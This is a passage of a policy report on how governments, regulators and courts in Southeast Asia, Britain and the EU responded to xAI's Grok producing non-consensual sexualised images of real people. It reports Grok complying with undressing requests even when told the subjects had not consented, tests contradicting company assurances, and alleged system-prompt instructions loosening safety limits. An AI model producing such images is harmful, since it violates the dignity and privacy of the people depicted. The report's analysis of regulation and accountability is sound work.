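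It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone tested Grok before access returned. Malaysia's regulator reviewed X's documents and confirmed that several measures were "functioning as intended", according to The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse* (2026). That suggests somebody tested the measures, but the minister described only a review of paperwork. In the Philippines, several agencies carried out a technical assessment, and a cybercrime official said, "We checked the safeguards". Yet the government relied on information from xAI when it concluded that the immediate problem was over. Indonesia accepted a written plan and left verification for later.

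A real test would not have been difficult. Reuters ran its second round of tests within a week of the Malaysian and Philippine decisions, and Grok still complied with most of the requests. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results don't prove that Grok did the same in the Philippines, where xAI may have set stricter limits. But the Philippine cybercrime agency had understood xAI to say that its platform would "no longer allow any content manipulation". If xAI did say that, and meant it to apply everywhere, the Reuters tests showed within days that it was untrue.

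The companies may also have offered these governments little new. X gave Malaysia its assurances a week after announcing worldwide restrictions on image editing, and the controls it described to the minister sound much the same. Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks came a few days before that announcement and could have influenced it, but so many other governments were pressing X that week that it's hard to say how much.

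If X or xAI broke a promise, the main sanction would be another block. The threat is credible in Indonesia, where the ministry blocked more than 2.7 million pieces of online content in 2025, most of them related to gambling. But a second block would have the same gaps as the first unless the government found a way to block Grok inside X.

On 13 January, Malaysia's MCMC said it had also appointed solicitors for a case against X and xAI, but did not specify what the proceedings would involve (Free Malaysia Today, *MCMC presses ahead with legal action against X over user safety*, 2026). Fahmi said he would review the eight-million-user threshold so that the penalties in the Online Safety Act could apply to X. In February the regulator published two draft codes on how companies should meet their duties under the Act. The law firm LHAG (2026) presents them as practical guidance that the Grok affair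 had shown to be missing. The codes would have little effect on X while it remains below the threshold.

### The objection that blocking harms lawful speech

Musk called attempts to block Grok or X censorship. He also pointed out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT can put people in bikinis. When Kompas tested this, ChatGPT responded with concerns about sexualised clothing and the subject's age, while Gemini complied. Musk therefore had a point about unequal treatment, though neither rival automatically posted the results under strangers' photographs.

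The better objection is that Grok answers questions about almost anything, so blocking the whole service also cuts off people who have never asked it for a picture. The powers are also broad. In July 2022 Indonesia used the same regulation to block PayPal, Yahoo, the games store Steam and five other sites because they had not registered with the government. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, intervened in a lawsuit over those blocks, and its brief, ICJ (2023), sets out the ministry's reasons. Indonesia and Malaysia also have strict rules on pornography, as Ang (2026) notes in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, so "prohibited content" can include material that is lawful elsewhere.

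The governments replied that they were protecting people's rights and that the blocks were temporary. Meutya called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The MCMC described its restriction as "preventive and proportionate". Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, largely accepts this defence, arguing that all three governments justified the blocks on grounds of digital safety and rights rather than religious morality, and that they had long experience of blocking pornography and gambling sites.

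But Trajano also warns that separate national bans can push users towards less regulated services and leave people unprotected where the rules are weakest. She prefers common standards across Southeast Asia, including risk assessments and talks with regulators before a company enters the market. The head of Mafindo, an Indonesian group that fights misinformation, backed the Grok block and told Kompas that the government should also block 19 nudification apps that researchers had identified. The speech objection to blocking those apps is much weaker, because apps built to undress people have little lawful use.

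Whether the Grok blocks were proportionate depends largely on whether the governments could have done something narrower. Only the company could switch off picture editing and leave the rest running. Malaysia asked for safeguards twice and got replies about user reports, so its claim to have acted proportionately is fairly strong. The Philippines' claim is weaker, because it had no local complaints and X had just announced restrictions, though these soon proved incomplete. The blocks probably did little harm to lawful users in either country. Malaysia's lasted 12 days and the Philippines' five, and people in the Philippines could still use Grok, or misuse it, through X.

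## The United Kingdom's investigation of X

In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. The UK did not block Grok or X. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by early December, and the Act gives it little power over xAI, which develops Grok. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is investigating both X and xAI. Parliament has created new offences, and the MP Jess Asato is suing xAI.

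### The duties at issue

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened its case the following Monday, 12 January. The case is about how X runs its service, not particular pictures. Ofcom (2026) explained in its announcement that it judges whether platforms have taken appropriate steps to protect people in Britain and does not tell them which posts to remove.

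X must carry out a risk assessment, a written analysis of how users could encounter illegal content on the service, and update it before making any significant change. This duty took effect in March 2025. X must also take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, and must remove such content swiftly once it knows about it.

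The risk assessment may be the easiest part of the case to decide. If the launch of picture editing on 29 December was a significant change, the company should have updated its assessment beforehand, and Ofcom can find out whether it did by demanding the document. When someone asked whether X had submitted its assessment, Ofcom refused to answer because the law bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business through such demands. Ofcom's reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), adds that platforms must complete an assessment but have to submit it only if Ofcom asks.

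Whether X met its other duties is more debatable. X can say that it restricted Grok about two weeks after the surge began, though many of the pictures stayed online.

Ofcom's first step is to gather evidence, and it sent X legally binding information requests the week after it opened the case. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional notice of contravention and set out its evidence. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

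Even a clear win for Ofcom would have limited reach, because the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people outside Britain see. X could therefore hide an illegal picture of a British woman from British users and leave it visible to everyone else.

### Why Ofcom is not investigating xAI

The Act covers X because its users share content with each other. It also covers some chatbots, but not everything they generate. Under Ofcom's reading of the Act, set out on 3 February (Ofcom, 2026), the rules for a picture depend on where the user makes it and who else can see it.

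| What the user does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Asks @grok for a picture, which it posts on X | X must assess the risk, take steps to prevent illegal pictures and remove them |
| Makes a picture with a chatbot that lets users share pictures with one another | The chatbot's provider can have the same duties |
| Gets search results through a chatbot | The chatbot's provider can have duties about illegal results |
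| Makes a pornographic picture in a private chat | The provider must keep children out with effective age checks |
| Makes any other picture in a private chat | Nothing |

Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. That is a serious gap because journalists had found worse material on Grok's own website than on X.

In February Ofcom was still considering a narrower case against xAI, over whether Grok's age checks keep children away from pornography. Such a case could end in a fine without addressing whether Grok should generate images that undress people at all. Ofcom has already fined a nudification site for lacking robust age checks.

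The distinction between a private chatbot and a sharing service may also be less clear than it seemed in February. The public pages that WIRED found on Grok's website in June look much like sharing, though Ofcom would have to decide whether they bring the website under the Act's duties on illegal content.

### The audit and the narrower case

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers examined X and its built-in version of Grok. They used Ofcom-managed accounts and devices and kept contact with other users to a minimum, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, describes the work as a behavioural audit and dates the announcement to 17 February.

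The notice describes observing X's functions. This was potentially better evidence than the assurances that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had relied on, because Ofcom could see what the product did. However, the notice does not specify whether the researchers asked Grok for pictures. Requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent had just become an offence, but the researchers could have used photographs of themselves, as the Reuters reporters had.

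Ofcom's case page does not include the audit's findings. If the researchers read Grok's public replies, they probably saw abuse, because Fontana and colleagues found sexualised fakes of real people in those replies every day during nearly the same weeks.

The only fault that Ofcom has publicly described is that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still open pornography behind X's age check, though only in certain circumstances. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), states that this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem.

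On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It stopped examining X's risk assessment for children, its duties to keep children safe, and its handling of complaints about content harmful to children. Ofcom made no findings on these matters and may return to them if new information appears. It was already planning separate research on what child accounts can see on X.

The investigation still covers sexual images of children even though Ofcom dropped the children's duties, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it. It also still covers intimate images of adults. Ofcom mainly set aside the question of whether children could see lawful pornography. That makes sense if the aim is to reach a decision about Grok sooner, which is roughly the reason Ofcom gave.

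The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok that day, but the article does not describe them, and Ofcom's case page lists none. Ofcom promised another update "later this year". On 2 December the page still listed the case as open and showed no updates after October.

Ofcom's October announcement also covered promises X made in May to review British users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, and to send the regulator performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom confirmed these promises do not concern Grok's pictures. X's first report showed that it had met the agreed targets, although Ofcom remained concerned about how X handles such content. The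 promises show that Ofcom can get measurable targets from X without first finding a breach.

### Whether the investigation is too slow

Politicians were pressing Ofcom to act on X before the picture-editing feature existed. More than 30 MPs and peers wrote to its chief executive in November 2025 asking for an urgent investigation into whether X was meeting its legal duties, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation*. When Ofcom opened the Grok case, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*). The next day, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) doubted in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* that the process would be quick, partly because the Act relies heavily on risk assessments the public cannot see.

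Ofcom replied in February that investigations like this typically take months. It has to give the company a full chance to respond, and it said a fair process ensures decisions are "robust, effective, and that they stick". This concern is reasonable in X's case, because Musk has repeatedly attacked the Online Safety Act as a threat to free speech and his company would probably challenge a large fine. If a court overturned the decision because Ofcom had rushed it, victims would have no result after their wait.

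The argument for care best explains the delay in deciding whether X's measures were proportionate, because that requires evidence about how X's systems worked and what else it could have done. It is a weaker explanation for the delay in deciding whether X updated its risk assessment before 29 December, since Ofcom has been able to demand the documents since January. Ofcom might have reached a separate decision on that point sooner, but this would have left the more important questions open and given X two decisions to contest.

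Ofcom says it can require specific changes to a service only after it has found a breach. In March, by contrast, the Amsterdam court was able to order xAI and X to stop producing unlawful images because it did not have to settle liability first. To act faster, Ofcom can ask a court for a much less targeted interim order, which would cut off X's income or block the site. But the legal threshold for these orders is high, and Ofcom said it would be unlikely to seek them routinely because of the effect on free expression.

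In practice, much depends on what X agrees to change while the case is open. The age-check fault shows that voluntary changes can work quickly, but Ofcom had found a specific defect there and nobody at X seems to have defended it. Grok's image editing, by contrast, was a popular feature that X had announced with pride. Public tests kept producing sexualised pictures of real people for months after X said it had dealt with the problem.

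### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Data protection law gives Britain a more direct way to investigate xAI. The ICO contacted X and xAI in early January about the pictures and opened formal investigations of both on 3 February, the same day Ofcom explained why it could not pursue xAI over the pictures. The ICO is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok.

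Data protection law applies when a company processes information about a real person, even if nobody else sees the result. The ICO's investigation can therefore cover a picture that someone makes of a colleague in the Grok app, even when the Online Safety Act does not. The investigation covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how it deployed it. ICO (2026) lists technical design choices among the things it will analyse, so the investigation may cover decisions that xAI made long before any user uploaded a photograph.

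As in the Amsterdam case, data protection law may not cover sexual pictures of children who do not exist. The ICO's maximum fine is lower than Ofcom's, at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the ICO can also issue enforcement notices. When it announced the investigation, it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach, and it said it would not comment further while the work continued.

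### New offences and the chatbot gap

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to, was already a crime in Britain before February 2026. Creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, after the first wave of Grok pictures, so prosecutors cannot charge someone merely for making an intimate fake of an adult in early January. They would have to show that the person shared it, which is difficult when the user typed a request and the @grok account published the result.

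The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, goes further. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Act makes the offences of creating and requesting these images "priority offences", so platforms will have to prevent such content from appearing as well as remove it. The Act also requires platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, and makes it a crime to defy a final Ofcom decision about intimate images.

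The Act's ban on nudification tools also covers adapting or possessing one, and it applies to companies as well as individuals. It is uncertain whether the ban could apply to a general chatbot with weak safeguards. The government's assurance to developers of general models concerned the separate ban on CSAM generators, but prosecutors would probably find it much easier to bring a case over a dedicated undressing app than over Grok.

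Many of these measures do not help victims immediately. Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing for police forces. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Closing the gap for standalone chatbots will take longer. On 16 February the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). As Osborne Clarke explains, the new Act lets a minister extend those duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. Grok would clearly fit that description. The new Act does not impose the duties itself, although UKTN's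 report suggested that it did.

Baroness Kidron criticised this approach in the House of Lords on 18 March. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that a very broad power "is not matched by substance". She said that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and that the police have no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot harms a child. The point about complaints applies directly to the women who reported pictures to X and heard nothing. The point about perpetrators fits a chatbot that grooms or manipulates a child better than it fits the Grok pictures, because each of those began with a person's request.

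The Lords voted that day for a stronger measure, making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred regulation and was expected to oppose the change in the Commons, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Law firms' accounts of the outcome differ. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* lists such an offence in the final Act, but Osborne Clarke's longer account does not mention one. The difference matters to developers because criminal liability for a model's output is a far greater threat than a minister's power to write rules later.

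### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

Asato's case could resolve questions about Grok's design that Ofcom cannot. On 6 January she condemned the use of AI to digitally undress women. Around 11 January, users began asking Grok for sexualised pictures of her, and the next day she said publicly that she had not consented. One resulting video, made from a television interview she had given, showed a group of men assaulting her. Her lawyers say it included details that no user had requested.

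She filed her claim at the High Court in London in early June, as AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk’s company* (2026) reported. In the detailed version, which followed in late July, she accuses xAI of misusing her private information and breaking data protection law. She holds the company responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok, as well as for the images Grok published. One of the provisions she relies on requires companies to build data protection into their products from the start. Her lawyers say nobody has applied privacy and data protection law to an AI developer in this way before.

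Much of the claim concerns Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot for every conversation. Asato's lawyers say xAI used it to tell Grok that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They also allege that xAI had weakened earlier safety filters. The court papers quoted by GDN Online include another instruction, not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity".

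xAI could cite that last instruction in its defence, but it would have offered little protection in January. Creating an intimate fake of an adult was not yet a crime in Britain, so Grok could have obeyed the instruction and still made the picture. Publishing one without consent was already illegal, and on X Grok did both at once. The instruction to assume good intent doesn't explain everything either. Reuters reporters told Grok outright that the people in their photographs had not agreed, and it usually complied anyway. That suggests a weakness in the model's training or filters as well as in its instructions.

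Asato wants damages, a declaration that xAI broke the law, and an order to delete every copy of the images. She also wants the court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate such pictures of her. xAI had filed no defence by late July but has since denied liability.

The order would be the most important remedy for other people, and the hardest to design. To block pictures of Asato, xAI would need to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads, which means keeping data about her face. That conflicts with her request that the court stop the company from training on her data. Refusing to sexualise any real person would avoid the conflict and protect everyone else too, and X promised something close to this for its public account in January. If Asato won damages, she would show that victims of Grok's deepfakes can obtain redress. According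 to Computer Weekly, none had done so when she filed the claim.

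## European investigations of X and xAI

On 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its case, the European Commission began proceedings against X over Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December. In the Netherlands, Offlimits won its court order against xAI and X five weeks after filing. Ireland's data protection regulator has also opened an inquiry into X, and French prosecutors are running a criminal investigation.

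### The duty to assess risks

The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them, so Articles 34 and 35 oblige it to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

A systemic risk is a harm that a platform's design or use can cause on a large scale. The Commission is examining how X handled three such risks: the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. The EU case can therefore cover pictures that were degrading but legal, as many of the bikini edits may have been. Ofcom's case has not been able to cover such pictures since it narrowed in October.

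X must assess its risks every year. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before launching it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X had to send the Commission a report of any such assessment.

Most of the laws that governments have used against Grok apply only after someone has made or shared a picture. The duty to write an analysis applies earlier, but a company could produce a long document after very little testing. Much therefore depends on how critically the Commission reads the analysis.

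### The Commission's case

The Commission announced that the risks from Grok, including manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM, "seem to have materialised". IT-Online reports that the Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them about antisemitic posts by the @grok account that summer. X launched picture editing three months later.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that it was also analysing risks linked to Grok other than the pictures, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission also extended a case it had opened in December 2023 to cover X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the extension includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok.

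While the case is open, the Commission can demand information and carry out inspections, and it can impose interim measures if X does too little to fix the problem, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping because X's European company is in Dublin.

The Commission can also accept binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 when TikTok promised to show complete advertisements in its public advertising archive and update the archive within 24 hours. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok has up to 12 months to comply and that the Commission will monitor it. These commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike the general assurances X gave Indonesia.

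If the European Commission thinks X broke the law, it must first issue preliminary findings. Under the procedure described in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company may then examine the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a final decision only after these steps, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

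### What X wrote in its risk reports

In Britain, the public can't see X's risk assessments, but the EU requires the largest platforms to publish reports on theirs. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle examined X's reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), written on 3 December, while the Commission's investigation was still open.

None of the three annual reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but judged that it had the risk under control and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also found that X treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. These measures would not stop an adult from asking Grok for a sexual picture of a child.

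The "low risk" label is weaker evidence against X than it appears, because it seems to describe the risk that remained after X's controls, and X may have written it before the image-editing feature existed. The earliest of the three reports probably also predates Grok's arrival on X.

But the omission of Grok from the later reports is hard to excuse. X users had been able to generate images with it since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). If X's latest annual report came too early to cover image editing, the separate assessment before launch was more important.

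The Commission knows whether X sent it such an assessment, but the public does not. This may be the simplest question in the case, as the equivalent question is in Britain. X's best reply would be that it had no reason to expect a new editing button to have a critical impact. That is hard to believe, because X was already selling a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and had just received the Commission's questions about Grok.

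The Commission has also criticised other companies' risk assessments. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for relying on general information about online retail instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. In preliminary findings on children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes both cases. On 3 December the Commission also criticised Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures. Temu and Meta had at least assessed the risks in some form, whereas X had left Grok out of its assessment.

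Vergnolle, citing internal documents, also reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. If the staffing figure is right, the company had few people who could properly examine a new feature before launch.

### Whether Grok is a separate service

X could argue, with some justification, that it did not have to assess Grok because Grok is a different service. xAI develops and maintains the model and offers it through its own website and apps. A separate Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, runs X in the EU, and the Commission opened its proceedings against X.

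Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and rejected the argument. She distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Amsterdam District Court applied different laws, but its account of how people move between X and Grok helps to test the argument.

| How someone uses Grok | Connection with X | Strength of the "separate service" defence |
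|---|---|---|
| Tags @grok under a post | The request and the picture both appear on X | Very weak |
| Presses "Edit image with Grok" on X | X sends the user to Grok's app or website, where a "Share on X" button leads back | Weak |
| Opens Grok's app or website directly | None, unless the user shares the picture on X | Fairly strong |

The defence is weakest for the pictures that @grok posted on X. The evidence of harm is also strongest for these pictures, since all the large counts of sexualised images concern them. The defence is only slightly stronger for the editing button, because although the user makes the picture outside X, X chose to put the button on other people's photographs.

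The defence may well succeed when someone opens the Grok app directly and keeps the picture to themselves. A decision against X could then fail to cover that use, much as the Online Safety Act does in Britain.

X's companies do not seem to have used this defence in Amsterdam. The judge noted that they had not claimed that X does more to stop unlawful pictures from spreading than Grok does to stop users from making them. Because users can easily switch between the two, the judge applied the doubts about Grok's safeguards to X as well.

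### The Dutch court order

Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were acting too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026, received no answer, and filed its case on 19 February.

The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, six days before the hearing. They said their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could produce CSAM or intimate images of real people without consent. They also said xAI had strengthened its protections for children around 4 January and, by 20 January, had placed worldwide restrictions on pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters ran its second round of tests a week later, and Grok still complied with most requests, though the requests were not specifically for revealing clothing.

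The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said that its tests still produced illegal material. The lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts and dates so that xAI could investigate. The request was reasonable, because a developer can't easily fix a fault it can't reproduce, but it was somewhat inconsistent with their insistence that there was no fault. On the same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

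The companies told the court that they had tried Offlimits' prompts themselves and that Grok had refused. The judge considered this insufficient and found contradictions in the companies' position. They said Grok could not produce CSAM, but also that no developer could guarantee perfect compliance. The safeguards they described covered Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not in the standalone app.

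Offlimits had weaker evidence about children. It submitted a clearly sexualised picture of a fictional girl it said was about 14. She was not nude, and the judge could not establish that she was a minor, so the judgment does not decide whether the picture was legal. The judge considered it enough that users could push Grok towards illegal material and that the companies had not shown their safeguards would work.

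Offlimits therefore only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often Grok produced illegal images. The companies failed to dispel that doubt. The judge also pointed out that an order would not burden the companies if Grok really could not make such images.

The order forbids X from offering Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach. For X Corp., the American company, the ban applies only to undressing images of people living in the Netherlands, because the judge found no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional children that the company distributes abroad. Each company must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied.

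PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) notes that the often-quoted €10 million penalty cap applies to each of the three defendants, so together they could owe €30 million. A company that ignored the order would reach its cap after 100 days and owe nothing more unless Offlimits went back to court. The threat of losing Grok on X probably gives the defendants a stronger reason to comply.

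It is unclear whether the companies complied, appealed or paid any penalty. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam District Court issued ruling in Stichting Offlimits v X* (2026) lists only the March ruling in its timeline, which does not rule out an appeal. The written confirmations go to Offlimits, so the public can't readily check them.

### The Irish data protection inquiry

Offlimits could take its GDPR claim to a Dutch court because the regulation lets people sue where they live. Among regulators, the authority in the country where a company has its European base normally takes the lead. For X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Its inquiry can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover and an order to change how X handles personal data. Like Britain's ICO, the commission can consider unpublished pictures of real people.

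The Irish regulator's power over xAI is less certain. According to the Amsterdam judgment, X's privacy policy names the Irish company as responsible for European users' data, while xAI's policy names xAI itself. An inquiry into X could therefore cover the @grok account but not the standalone app. If xAI has no European base of its own, regulators in other EU countries could act against it directly, without waiting for the Irish regulator.

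### Why the court was faster

| Case | Began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offlimits against xAI and X | 19 February 2026 | Court order, 26 March 2026 | 35 days |
| Commission on Grok | 26 January 2026 | No published findings by early December | More than 10 months so far |
| Commission on X's verification, advertising archive and data access | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 2 years |
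| Commission on Meta's scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | More than 2½ years |

The Grok case is not yet slow by the Commission's own standards. Comparing its speed with that of the Amsterdam court is a little unfair, because the court did not examine X's internal records or set a fine for past conduct. Like Ofcom, the Commission needs a decision that can withstand a legal challenge, and X is already contesting its previous fine.

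The Commission could have sought something closer to the Dutch order through interim measures, which exist for urgent cases, but it does not appear to have used them against Grok. In January it could reasonably wait to see whether X's new restrictions worked. By late March a court had found good reason to doubt that they did, and Fontana and colleagues had just collected five weeks of examples from Grok's public replies. X may have privately made changes that persuaded the Commission to hold back, but if so, neither has disclosed them.

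### The earlier fine and American opposition

The €120 million fine, the first penalty under the DSA, was for violations unrelated to Grok's pictures. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive lacked important information, and that it did not give researchers effective access to public data, as eucrim explains. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct violations in that earlier case, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the approval doesn't settle the Grok case.

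Better access would have made it easier for outside researchers such as Fontana and colleagues to check whether the January restrictions on Grok worked.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support the company. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that a senior department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". US officials have also criticised the DSA as online censorship. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission had "a solid case". He did not expect the dispute to affect trade talks with Washington.

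The objection about jurisdiction is weak for X itself, because an Irish company runs the platform for users in the EU. It would be stronger if the Commission tried to regulate xAI's conduct in the United States.

The charge of censorship is weak in the Grok case, because American law also bans publishing the worst of this material. The charge would be stronger if the Commission penalised X over pictures that were lawful but harmful to well-being. It would mostly not apply to a decision about the missing risk assessment.

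Vergnolle fears that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA in a case involving CSAM, it will have little chance of doing so on disputed subjects such as disinformation. She also questions whether the EU's new ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect the week she was writing, is a better answer than enforcing existing rules.

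## The EU ban on AI systems without safeguards against sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to sites built to digitally undress people and to general image generators and chatbots that lack adequate safeguards. Much of what Grok produced in January would probably have fallen outside the ban, because it does not cover pictures of people in bikinis. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still online.

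The Grok pictures created much of the political support for the ban. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were backing one by early February. He also reported doubts about whether lawmakers could legally add it to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the bill they were discussing, which mostly eases the AI Act by delaying some duties and simplifying paperwork. On 7 May, negotiators agreed to include the ban, and the finished law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

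### Which pictures the ban covers

The regulation adds two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the official wording. One entry covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented.

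The other entry covers CSAM as an older EU directive defines it. It does not require an identifiable child, so it applies to sexual images of children who do not exist, which data protection law could not cover in the Amsterdam case. An exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence. This exception lets countries protect conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

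The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives most of the detail about the ban in recital 12. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles. The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, bare buttocks, and women's bare breasts or nipples. A depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body seems credible, however absurd the setting. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

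Applied to pictures of a real woman who has not consented, these definitions give roughly the following results.

| What the picture shows | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Her in a bikini | No |
| Her in a bikini and a suggestive pose | Probably not, unless the pose amounts to sexually explicit activity |
| Her from behind in a thong | Probably, because it exposes the buttocks |
| Her in underwear transparent enough to show her nipples | Probably |
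| Her naked on the surface of Mars | Yes, if her body looks real |
| Her as a naked cartoon character | No |
| An existing nude photograph of her with a new background | No, because the edit exposes nothing more |

Drawing the line at exposed intimate parts leaves room for legitimate products, such as the try-on apps mentioned in Recital 12, which show customers how clothes would look on them. A swimwear shop could hardly offer such an app if all generated images of people in bikinis were illegal. Recital 14 justifies the ban as a limited restriction on free expression, partly because it applies only to realistic pictures of identifiable people.

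But the ban does not cover pictures altered to show a person in underwear, which many people would call nudification. Offlimits (2025), in a study of ten nudification sites, defined a nudification tool as one that removes a person's clothes or leaves them in underwear.

### When a provider breaks the law

The ban applies when a provider puts a system on the EU market or into service, so a company may still develop a model that can make sexual deepfakes. A single such image does not establish a breach, so Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) overstate the ban when they write, in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, that the agreement makes developers of large models directly responsible if people use them to create non-consensual nudes. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show one of two things.

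The simpler case is a system intended to make the banned material, such as a site that advertises undressing anyone in a photograph. Safeguards don't affect whether such a system is banned. Under Recital 12, a system intended for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect the consent of the person depicted and to prove it afterwards, so it would not be enough for an operator to say that its site is only for people who have consented.

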